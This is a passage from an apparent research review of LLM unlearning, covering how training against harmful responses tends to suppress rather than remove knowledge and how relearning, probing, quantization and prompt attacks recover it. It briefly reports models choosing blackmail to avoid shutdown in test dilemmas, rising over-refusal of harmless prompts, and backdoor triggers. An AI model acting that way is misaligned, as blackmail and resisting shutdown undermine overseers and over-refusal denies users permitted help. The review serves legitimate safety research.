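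When Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using only one type of harm, such as malware, the model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The effect transferred strongly between almost all pairs of harm types. Losing facts about malware can't explain the drop in hate speech, which requires no knowledge of programming. In a control experiment, the researchers couldn't separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way.

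The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. A little training on harmful examples also brought back most of the harmful responses. Some of these looked like instructions but had no usable content, so the models may have lost some know-how.

Deleting weights is different from training with NPO, so these results show that a shared component exists but not that Safe Unlearning acts on it. Orgad and colleagues also found no separable component in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B after disabling its refusals, and they attribute this to the model's lack of explicit alignment training. Yet Safe Unlearning's effect spread to unseen requests on Mistral as well. Either Safe Unlearning created a shared component in Mistral, or something else also contributes to the spread.

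### A test with harmless questions

One way to decide between the two explanations is to ask the model harmless questions that need the same facts as the harmful responses. The model should do worse on these questions if the training removed the facts, and just as well as before if the training suppressed a way of responding.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test using 100 harmless questions that GPT-4o wrote to relate to the harmful responses. For example, one harmful response recommended a virtual private network (VPN) to hide the user's address when downloading pirated files, and the matching question asked about legal uses of a VPN. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of the questions and Mistral to 99%. Llama's answer about VPNs included the fact that they hide the user's address, which was also in the response it had trained against.

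The researchers present this as a sign that unlearning does little damage to harmless knowledge, but it also weakens their claim about forgetting. If the model keeps facts even from the responses it was trained against, it has probably also kept facts about subjects that never appeared in training.

Many of the questions were too easy to be conclusive, though. A model can explain how a cash machine works without knowing how to attach a card skimmer to it. A better test would ask about the specific facts in each harmful response, for both the training requests and the unseen ones, and compare the model's accuracy before and after unlearning. It would also need to cover the most dangerous details, but these may have no harmless use to ask about, so researchers need other evidence for them, such as a relearning test.

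In their limitations section, Zhang and colleagues say that unlearning may have unknown defects and leave a systematic investigation to later work. They don't directly address the possibility of suppression. They also note that the model groups harmful responses together despite large differences in meaning, and that the reason is unknown. This grouping fits a general feature of harmful responses better than it fits shared facts.

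*SoSBench* (2025) tests models on dangerous scientific requests and separates safe responses that come from a lack of knowledge from those in which the model has the knowledge but does not reveal it. It reports that most safe responses are of the second kind. The same distinction would be useful in tests of unlearned models.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, offer a more detailed way to measure lost facts. They generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles at different distances from 584 topics in the biology part of WMDP. For each distance d, they calculated:

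```
ripple(d) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after),
            over topics at distance d from the target
```

Eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology, tested on Llama 3 8B, all reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target. The drop generally shrank with distance from the target, although two methods did lasting damage at every distance. One would expect this pattern if the training affected knowledge of a subject.

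Zhang and colleagues also tested two of the eight methods, RMU and the method behind Circuit Breaker. When the target was hazardous biology, the effects followed the subject matter. When the forget set consisted of harmful responses, the effects crossed subjects but left harmless questions mostly unaffected. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but it suggests that where the effects spread depends more on the examples than on the method.

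Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. A conclusive test therefore needs new questions, because a model may do badly on the original ones and still have most of the knowledge.

Even when the target is information, unlearning can spread to related data without making it unrecoverable. *PrivUn* (2026) studied the unlearning of personal data, including data from the Enron email collection. Training on only 5% of the forget set reduced recovery of both the forget set and associated data to below 1% under one kind of attack, but recovery of both remained high under another. The spread didn't follow social connections between people, which suggests that it came from shared representations rather than logically connected facts.

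### Over-refusal as a cost of spread

The spread that protects against unseen harmful requests can also make a model refuse harmless ones. On Llama, Safe Unlearning raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 4.0% to 29.6%. Most users would see a smaller increase, because few everyday requests look as harmful as XSTest's prompts. But a model that refuses nearly a third of those prompts has learned to avoid more than harmful responses. MMLU doesn't reveal the problem, because its questions rarely look harmful.

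The amount of over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, varies with the training method and the model. Llama trained with Circuit Breaker had an over-refusal rate of 5.2% and a harmful-response rate of 3.9%, but it often answered harmful requests with nonsense, while Safe Unlearning usually produced a readable refusal. On Mistral, over-refusal after Safe Unlearning was only 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues say that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data can greatly reduce over-refusal.

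*RepSelect* (2026) uses a retain set for a similar purpose. Its forget set consists of harmful pairs about animal abuse, a subject that needs no special knowledge. Each pair has a harmless counterpart in the retain set with the same context but a different key idea, such as "nurture" in place of "torture". The model therefore can't satisfy both the forget and retain losses by avoiding the subject of animals or a particular writing style.

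Orgad and colleagues also found that their altered models became more cautious in general and refused more harmless questions about financial advice. They think this happens because alignment training has linked harmful responses to the topics that the model learned to refuse, so a change to one affects the other. But greater caution explains only part of the protection, because harmful responses also fell sharply in models that could no longer refuse. Those models often produced incoherent text instead.

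The effects of unlearning can spread in ways that make a model less safe. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) unlearned refusals in one area and found that refusals also declined in other areas with similar internal representations.

### When the effect stays narrow

The requests in HarmBench's standard set are all fairly explicit, and many ask for instructions, so the training and test requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment differ in subject but have much the same form. To try other forms, the researchers attacked the unlearned Llama with 240 requests from a broader benchmark. Many of the failures involved subtle harms, such as sorting people's profiles in a way that could produce biased results, or requests that are harmful only in some contexts. Requests for persuasive falsehoods were also difficult, because they can be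 answered with many different arguments. The training seems to have suppressed something closer to "helping with an obviously harmful request" than to harm in general.

Unlearning a narrower behaviour may not even generalise to new examples of that behaviour. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then applied GA to the cheating responses and ordinary training to questions without hints. On new questions, they measured how often a hint turned a right answer into the wrong one it suggested. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate fell only from 70.3% to 44.7%. For Qwen3-4B it fell to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly.

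Supervised training on correct answers worked much better, reducing the rate to 5.9% and 3.9% while keeping the models' accuracy. This is the opposite of the result on jailbreak prompts, where supervised refusals did poorly. One possible reason is that, apart from the decision to follow the hint, the cheating responses are ordinary reasoning about ordinary questions, so GA has little to suppress except the reasoning itself.

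Training on examples of good behaviour can also fail to carry over fully to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, but misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

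They then generated new responses using extra instructions that encouraged the model to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. This reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger version of the dataset reduced it to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can be risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

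The effect of a different dataset spread further beyond its examples. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, so the model itself never has to decide whether to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios and did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

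None of this was unlearning, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. The results are still relevant to harmful pairs, which are examples of what to avoid, without reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. What a model learns from a set of examples therefore depends partly on what it already associates with them. The effect of training on harmful pairs may spread widely in models that already group obviously harmful responses together, and much less for behaviours that the model doesn't already group in this way.

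## Removal and suppression: what each means and how to test for it

A model that stops giving harmful responses may still be able to produce them. *Suppression* means that the unwanted output stops under ordinary prompts, but what produces it stays in the weights. *Removal* means that what produces it is gone, so the model is like one that never learned the material. Testing for removal therefore requires comparing the model with one that never learned the material, and it isn't always clear which model that would be.

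### The retraining standard

For data deletion, the comparison is with a model retrained without the forget set, and Yoon and colleagues state this standard formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and Train the whole training procedure. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The standard therefore compares distributions of models rather than single models:

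```
exact:        distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F)  =  distribution of Train(D without F)
approximate:  distance between these two distributions  ≤  τ
```

Large language models rarely meet the exact standard, so most research uses the approximate one. The researcher chooses the tolerance τ and the kind of distance, which can compare either the weights or the models' answers to a set of prompts. One popular choice comes from research on privacy and uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every possible outcome S:

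```
Pr[unlearned model gives S]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[retrained model gives S] + δ
Pr[retrained model gives S]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[unlearned model gives S] + δ
```

If ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and the retrained model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the unlearned model must answer it correctly between about 18% and 22% of the time. A model that always refuses fails because it scores 0%.

### Why harmfulness has no reference model

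To apply this standard to harmful responses in general, a developer would need to find a part of the training data that makes the model harmful. Harmful pairs needn't come from the training data, and deleting every harmful document wouldn't be enough either, because a model can still write harmful instructions by combining harmless chemistry with the ordinary style of an instruction manual. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining can leave out particular documents but can't target a pattern that the model learned across many of them.

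Even if a developer could train such a reference model, it might not be a good one to imitate. Two research groups trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that both groups found that, after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered models. The groups' explanation was that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

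The developer therefore needs a policy that says what the model should and shouldn't do. The developer can't tell from the training data, for example, how much chemistry a policy against helping with bombs should cover. Yoon and colleagues show that knowledge targets can also be vague. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

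Some behaviours do have a reference model. An attacker can slip examples into the training data that make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. If the developer later identifies those examples, they form an exact forget set, and the reference is a model trained without them, which wouldn't respond to the trigger. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects. Harmfulness lacks a reference model because, unlike these planted behaviours, it has no identifiable source in the data.

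### Whether suppression should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that the term "machine unlearning" implies a causal claim, that the forget set no longer influences the model. Refusal training, GA, NPO and RMU are also called machine unlearning, but they don't guarantee this. Neither does knowledge editing, which replaces one assertion with another. Filters and special instructions don't change the weights at all. Any of these methods can work as intended while the forget set still influences the model.

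Their clearest example is a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and must later make the model unlearn them. If the model refuses every question in that dataset, a test on those questions will show perfect forgetting, but the model may still be better at mathematics from training on the solutions. Under the retraining standard, it must lose that improvement too, unless a model trained without the solutions would have been just as good.

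Yoon and colleagues answer two objections to using a retrained model as the standard. The first is that retraining a frontier model is too expensive. They reply that the expense doesn't change the standard, and suggest using a stand-in, such as a checkpoint saved before training on the forget set or a smaller retraining experiment, and stating what it can't show. The second objection is that the retrained model may behave badly, either by inventing answers or by giving the deleted information because it also appeared elsewhere in the training data. They accept both outcomes as correct for data deletion, and say that anyone who wants the model to stay silent regardless is asking for a policy rather than data deletion.

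They also agree that stopping the output is often all a developer needs, and that policy-driven methods are worth pursuing. But they object to calling such methods unlearning, because the word implies a guarantee that no one has tested. They are open to qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each has its own baseline and evidence.

Most of the field uses "unlearning" more loosely. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) states the retraining aim, then calls full retraining generally infeasible and settles for a model that no longer memorises the forget set. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, define unlearning as changing a model's parameters to eliminate or suppress knowledge or behaviours. Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether the intended result is removal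 or suppression, and think developers can prefer suppression when it meets their practical requirements.

Yao and colleagues explicitly rejected the retraining goal. They aimed instead for responses as different as possible from the forget set, and said that what counts as success depends on context. A model that always refuses would meet their aim but could fail the retraining standard, as in the example above.

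Yoon and colleagues are right that a low score on the forget set can't support a claim of removal. Their case for changing the vocabulary is weaker when researchers say plainly that they only want to stop an output, as Yao and colleagues did. Still, the word "unlearning" does cause confusion. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, an online progress report, proposes unlearning tendencies such as deceptiveness and cruelty. A commenter asked what the forget set would be and called "unlearning" a misleading name for training a model to do less of something. One of the report's researchers conceded that the name might mislead people.

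### Testing with prompts

If unlearned material reappears during a test, it must have come from either the model or the test. A test that fails to recover the material may have been too weak, or the model may have lost it. Tests differ mainly in how likely they are to miss material the model still holds.

The weakest test repeats the prompts from the forget set, or very similar ones. It can expose a method that didn't work, but a model can pass because it refuses, writes gibberish or has actually lost the information. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that weight-changing methods nonetheless rely on the assumption that a set of questions and answers is enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

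Rewording the prompts makes the test harder. Ren and colleagues describe a model trained with GA that answered a full question from the forget set incorrectly, but gave the right answer when the prompt contained only part of the question. In another study they review, software searched for a string of characters to add to each prompt and recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising the key words of a prompt was enough to bring knowledge back. It tested methods including GA, NPO, RMU and task-vector subtraction, and those that resisted tended to do so by damaging the model in general.

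Adding text in other languages to prompts can help too. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested RMU and ELM, another method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, on the WMDP biology questions. Padding the prompts with Hindi text raised ELM's accuracy but had no comparable effect on the other methods. Only 40% of RMU's answers were in the right format, but about 40% of those were correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

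A prompt can also be too powerful to test whether knowledge was removed. Some attacks don't change the prompt's wording but adjust the numbers that represent it inside the model until the model produces the wanted answer. Ren and colleagues report that this can make a model produce information it has never seen, because the attack is optimised using the answer. Anyone using such an attack should first try it on a model that never learned the material. If it works there too, success on the unlearned model isn't evidence that the knowledge remains.

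### Looking inside and compressing the weights

Prompting may not reveal all the information a model still holds, so researchers also train probes on its representations. If a probe can predict the right answer from them, the model has kept at least some of the information. That isn't necessarily a failure when the goal is to unlearn a behaviour.

A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence of removal. In the same prompt-attack experiments, probes recovered no meaningful information after RMU, yet other researchers have extracted hazardous knowledge from RMU models with handwritten jailbreak prompts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain that probes read only what the model computes for a given input, so they can miss information in the weights that the model isn't using.

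Quantization tests the weights more directly. It compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantization rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Rounding can't add facts about a pathogen or a novelist, so any that return must still have been in the weights. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which quantization brought back supposedly forgotten information. Many people compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, so they could undo unlearning by accident. But a method may pass this test only because it moved the weights too far for rounding to reverse the change.

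### Relearning, and what to compare it with

A relearning test needs a baseline, a similar model that never saw the material, because some material is easy for any model to learn. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 80% accuracy after 50 training steps. If the baseline model needs 500 steps, the unlearned model had a head start, probably because its weights still held most of what it needed. If both need 50 steps, the test gives no evidence of suppression.

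The comparison model should have the same architecture, the same training apart from the forget set, and the same relearning examples. Otherwise, it may learn more slowly because it is a worse model in general. The unlearned model may also relearn slowly if unlearning has badly damaged it, even though much of the information is still there.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies this reasoning to image classifiers trained to forget one category. It scores how much of the category each model relearns, subtracts the score of a matched model retrained without that category, and counts only the excess as evidence that the model retained something. Models trained with two of the tested methods, Bad Teacher and DELETE, relearned a lot of the category, and more than the retrained model did.

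*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares facts that a model had learned earlier with facts it had been exposed to equally but never learned. The model relearned the first group faster than it learned the second in all three training runs, though the advantage was modest. To check whether practice at answering that type of question explained this, the paper also tests facts for which the model had first learned a wrong but plausible answer. That group had no consistent advantage, so the faster relearning came from having learned the particular facts.

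For language-model unlearning, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a retrained model as the reference. After Llama 2 had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, further training on the forget set quickly restored the knowledge when the unlearning method was GA, NPO or training to say "I don't know". The paper's own method, DareU, slowed the recovery, but less than retraining did.

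### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger thought the usual relearning test had two flaws. Researchers often had no reliable baseline for how fast relearning should be, and training on the forgotten facts could teach the model those facts again. They proposed training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others instead.

They start from a stricter definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the unlearned weights should be no more predictable from the true answer than from the false one. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning method:

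```
I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0
```

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. The definition makes sense only for facts that no one could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a procedure they call Retraining on T:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
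2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split them at random into T, with four fifths of the facts, and V, with the rest.
4. Train the unlearned model on T, then test it on V.

Nothing in T reveals the answers in V, so if accuracy on V recovers after training on T, the information must have been in the weights. The training undoes whatever stopped the model from answering. The progress report on selective unlearning suggests why this effect would extend from T to V. When the researchers unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. They think the model was mostly losing its ability to interpret the word "capital" in that context. If so, training on a few other capitals would be enough to restore that ability.

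Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on the dates of twentieth-century events, on general exam questions and on WMDP questions chosen to have little overlap. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They used RMU, GA combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers, and kept only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Their measure was:

```
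recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T
                ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training
```

The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU had lowered accuracy on the retain set to 25%, training on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 88% of that, or 52.8%, then about 79% of the above-chance accuracy would have come back. That would still mean most of the information had stayed in the model.

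The results differed for facts the model hadn't learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing would produce a rate of at least 25%, so those two methods can have left little information in the model. As a control, they took a model with no previous training on the birth years and trained it on T. Its accuracy on V reached at most 31.2%.

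This exception matters for benchmarks because TOFU also fine-tunes a model on invented people before unlearning them. A method that does well on TOFU, where NPO had its best results, may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind.

They also checked that the procedure can find deliberately hidden information. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some birthdays by training only the second half, so those facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%. A method that hid every fact in a different part of the model might still escape detection. The procedure also doesn't work for skills such as programming,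 because training on some examples of a skill always helps with others.

### Later tests and more durable methods

*BLUR* (2025) later found that further training improved answers to questions about the forgotten material on every dataset and for every method tested, including GA and NPO, even when the training text had little to do with the subject. More closely related text had a larger effect.

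*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that whether further training restores forgotten answers depends more on the form of the training sentences than on their subject. Training on questions in the same format about other people restored the answers, while training on text about the same people in a different format didn't. This fits the results on birthdays and dates, where T and V shared a format. The finding also suggests that unlearning had mainly taught the model not to answer questions of a certain form.

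Some newer methods resist relearning better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces JensUn and tests it by retraining the model on two of five forgotten topics. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. By contrast, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning recovered to 58% accuracy on the forget set in the paper's relearning tests. A score of 9 out of 60 suggests that the JensUn model retained little hidden knowledge, although testing a model that never learned the facts would show how many correct answers to expect from guessing.

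*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) presents a successor, JensUn++. The forgotten knowledge didn't resurface when the researchers trained the models further on the retain set, or when they unlearned four topics one after another. Training on the retain set is a milder test than Deeb and Roger's, because that set contains none of the material the model has learned to avoid. The failures are therefore common but perhaps not inevitable. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed methods up to mid-2026 and found none that produced a model equivalent to a retrained one.

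### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. Their filtered models also show what removal should look like, because they are close to the reference model that other experiments lack.

The researchers' filter flags any document containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. The strong version deletes every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents used in pretraining. A weaker version, used in a later stage of training, passes the flagged documents to a classifier and deletes only those classified as hazardous. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no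 overall loss outside biology.

Under ordinary prompts, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models treated with Circuit Breaker, but the two differed when the researchers trained them further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid Circuit Breaker but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

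The protection has limits, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and the full attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power, and point out that building the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000. Their models were also fairly small, had no instruction training and, even without filtering, knew less biology than similar public models.

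A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. In one test, models answered 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with the relevant abstract included with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit Breaker was better at stopping models from using the supplied information, because it interferes with how the model handles the subject, but no combination of defences withstood both the abstracts and further training.

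Filtering worked much less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to retrain towards harmful responses than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

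This changes how to interpret relearning tests of behaviour. In experiments by Sepahvand and colleagues, ten toxic examples were enough to make a Gemma model toxic again after RMU. That shows the protection is fragile, but a model with much less toxic text in its pretraining might learn to be abusive just as quickly. Rapid relearning is good evidence that a model still had factual information, such as a pathogen's properties, but a model may relearn rudeness quickly only because it can already write English and follow examples.

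### What each purpose requires

Suppression can be enough for a chatbot that runs on the provider's computers. Users can only send it prompts, and the provider can add filters, watch for attacks and replace the model if a problem appears. The suppression still has to work when requests are reworded or written in other languages. Shankar and colleagues consider it adequate against casual attempts to extract information but not against someone who searches systematically for a prompt that works. If the provider also lets customers fine-tune the model, it needs relearning tests too, because those customers could fine-tune it the same way the tests do.

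Leaving knowledge out of a model can also be useful when the model is hosted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without hazardous biology material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. The model's ability to use facts supplied in its context would then be an advantage.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* gives this as a reason to delete sensitive information from the weights themselves. The developer needs to remove hazardous knowledge, or filter it out before pretraining, and should test the result with long training runs on relevant data. For a behaviour such as abuse, a more practical goal is suppression that survives compression and ordinary fine-tuning, so that people who adapt the model for harmless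 purposes don't bring the behaviour back by accident. Stopping everyone from training it back in is unrealistic.

The retraining standard best fits legal requests to delete personal data, because the forget set consists of particular records. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often assume that this right covers trained models, but Bogen and colleagues say the question is still open. If the right does cover them, a model's refusal to discuss the person wouldn't be enough, since the records would still influence the weights. Developers could reduce the cost of retraining by handling many requests in one run.

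Retraining might not satisfy the person who asked for the removal because, as Bogen and colleagues stress, removing data from training doesn't guarantee anything about a model's output. If someone's medical history appeared in a leaked database and also in newspaper reports, a model retrained without the database could still repeat what the newspapers printed. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the reports too or suppress the answer.

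## Why training against harmful responses tends to suppress

Relearning tests show that unlearned material often comes back, but not why training left it in the weights. For harmful responses, there are three likely reasons. A model can lower the forget loss just by recognising harmful prompts. Training on the retain set preserves much of the information behind a harmful response, because harmless responses use it too. And a small change that blocks an ability usually lowers the loss sooner than removing the ability would.

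### Recognising the prompt is enough

The losses in GA, NPO and DPO depend only on the probabilities that a model gives to particular responses. If two models give the same probabilities, they have the same loss, even if one has lost an ability and the other only blocks it. Training against the harmful response therefore favours any change that makes it unlikely, including one that moves probability to another harmful token. For example, the model can learn to respond differently to prompts of the unwanted kind. This requires it to distinguish those prompts from others, but not to lose the underlying ability.

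Yao and colleagues came close to describing suppression in their discussion of hallucination. They trained models against wrong answers to deliberately misleading questions, and used the straightforward questions in TruthfulQA as the retain set. Although unlearning a wrong answer to one question seems unlikely to help with an unrelated one, they argued that the method should work on new questions. Their reason was that the model only needs to classify which questions to answer, and can learn this from the differences between the two sets. This also describes suppression, because a model that sorts questions this way could still retain all the false information it had before.

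Elsewhere in the paper, they treat the same kind of sorting as a fault. If the harmful pairs are questions and answers but the retain set is text from books, the model can decide how to respond from the format alone. In that case, they write, the model "does not truly unlearn the concept". They therefore used the same format for both sets, which removes one cue but leaves others, such as the wording and the harmfulness of the request.

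A model that uses harmfulness as a cue will also respond differently to harmful requests it has never seen, and it needs some representation of harmfulness to do so. The good results that Yao and colleagues got on unseen prompts could therefore mean that the models kept the concept of harmful behaviour. This explanation fits the results at least as well as theirs, which was that the models had forgotten the concept.

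Ren and colleagues call such a cue an unlearning signal. GA lowers the probability of every token in its examples, including ordinary words such as "Who is the author". The retain set also contains those words, so training on it reverses much of the effect on them. The effect remains for material that appears only in the forget set, and when that material appears in a prompt, the model acts as if it knew nothing about it.

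Without enough protection from a retain set, the damage is more general. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* gives the example "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", in which only the name and "killed" relate directly to the knowledge being unlearned. When the unlearning was too strong, the model ignored all the words in its prompts and wrote nonsense.

An experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows that a model can retain a fact it fails to give when asked. The researchers asked an unlearned model for the name of one of TOFU's invented authors, who was born in Kuwait City. They then asked again, but supplied the opening of the answer, up to the name. Across all stages of unlearning, the model gave the right name far more often when the opening was supplied, with a leakage score of about 0.9, so training had mainly stopped it from starting that kind of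 sentence.

### What the retain set protects

A model could stop giving bomb instructions by losing its knowledge of chemistry, but it would then do worse on the chemistry lessons in the retain set. The retain loss would rise, and training would restore the knowledge. Keeping that knowledge suits a developer who is targeting behaviour, but it also leaves the information behind the harmful response available to anything that bypasses the suppression.

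*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies this trade-off in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network compresses 16 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, into four and then reconstructs the original 16. Four numbers can't hold 16 features separately, so the features have to share them. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along the same line and tried to make the network stop reconstructing B.

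Removing the shared direction worked, but it raised the error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Training only the output stage to suppress B worked just as well and left the error on A unchanged. This suppression was also easy to undo. Restoring a single number, the constant added to B's output, raised detection of B from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In that experiment, the researchers froze the compression stage, so information about B had to survive. When they let the compression stage train as fast as the output stage, B's signal in it almost disappeared and restoring the constant no longer helped. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken B, because its signal interfered with theirs. More flexible detectors still found traces of it. A retain set therefore protects information that harmless outputs need, but can weaken information that interferes with them.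 Harmful responses rely mostly on things that harmless outputs also need, such as general knowledge and the ability to write clear instructions.

A small calculation shows how a retain loss can shift the work from removal to blocking. Let k be the strength of some knowledge that both a harmful and a harmless answer need. Let b be the strength of an inhibitor that acts only when the prompt is harmful. The forget loss falls as the harmful answer gets weaker, and the retain loss keeps the harmless answer at its original strength of 4:

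```
harmful answer  = k − b
harmless answer = k
total loss      = (k − b)² + (k − 4)²
```

Training starts with k = 4 and b = 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.1:

| Training steps | Knowledge k | Inhibitor b | Harmful answer k − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.19 | 2.69 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3.97 | 3.95 | 0.02 |

At first, training weakens the knowledge and strengthens the inhibitor. After three steps, the retain loss starts to rebuild the knowledge, while the inhibitor keeps growing. By step 50, the harmful answer has almost disappeared and the knowledge is nearly as strong as at the start. Without the retain loss, training would settle at k = 2 and b = 2, with half the knowledge removed. The example assumes that the inhibitor already distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A real model may have to learn this distinction.

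### Blocking takes less change than dismantling

A long harmful response depends on many parts of a model, and it can fail if only one of them stops working. Training then does little to remove the others. Under negative preference optimization (NPO), the gradient from a harmful prompt-response pair shrinks as the response becomes unlikely, so training may nearly stop while most of the ability is intact. Gradient ascent (GA) keeps lowering the response's probability, but it can do this by suppressing the response more strongly, without removing the ability.

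Refusal training is the clearest case. A model that opens with "I can't help with that" doesn't go on to give the dangerous details, so training can succeed by changing only the first few words. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this pattern, known as shallow alignment, to gradients that are strong for the early tokens of a response and weaken for later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that supervised fine-tuning and DPO change the model mainly near the start of the response and leave its later predictions close to those of the original model. If a user gets the model to begin a harmful response, training then does little to stop it from continuing. This explanation fits refusal training better than GA, which also pushes directly against the later tokens of harmful responses.

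In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested a series of models whose weights lay on a straight line between those of an original model and an unlearned one. Moving along the line first suppressed the model's recall of the exact text, and deeper forgetting came only later. Training didn't follow this line, so the result is indirect evidence about what happens during training. They also conclude from tests of this kind that most approximate unlearning methods work differently inside the model from retraining.

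### What DPO changed in GPT-2

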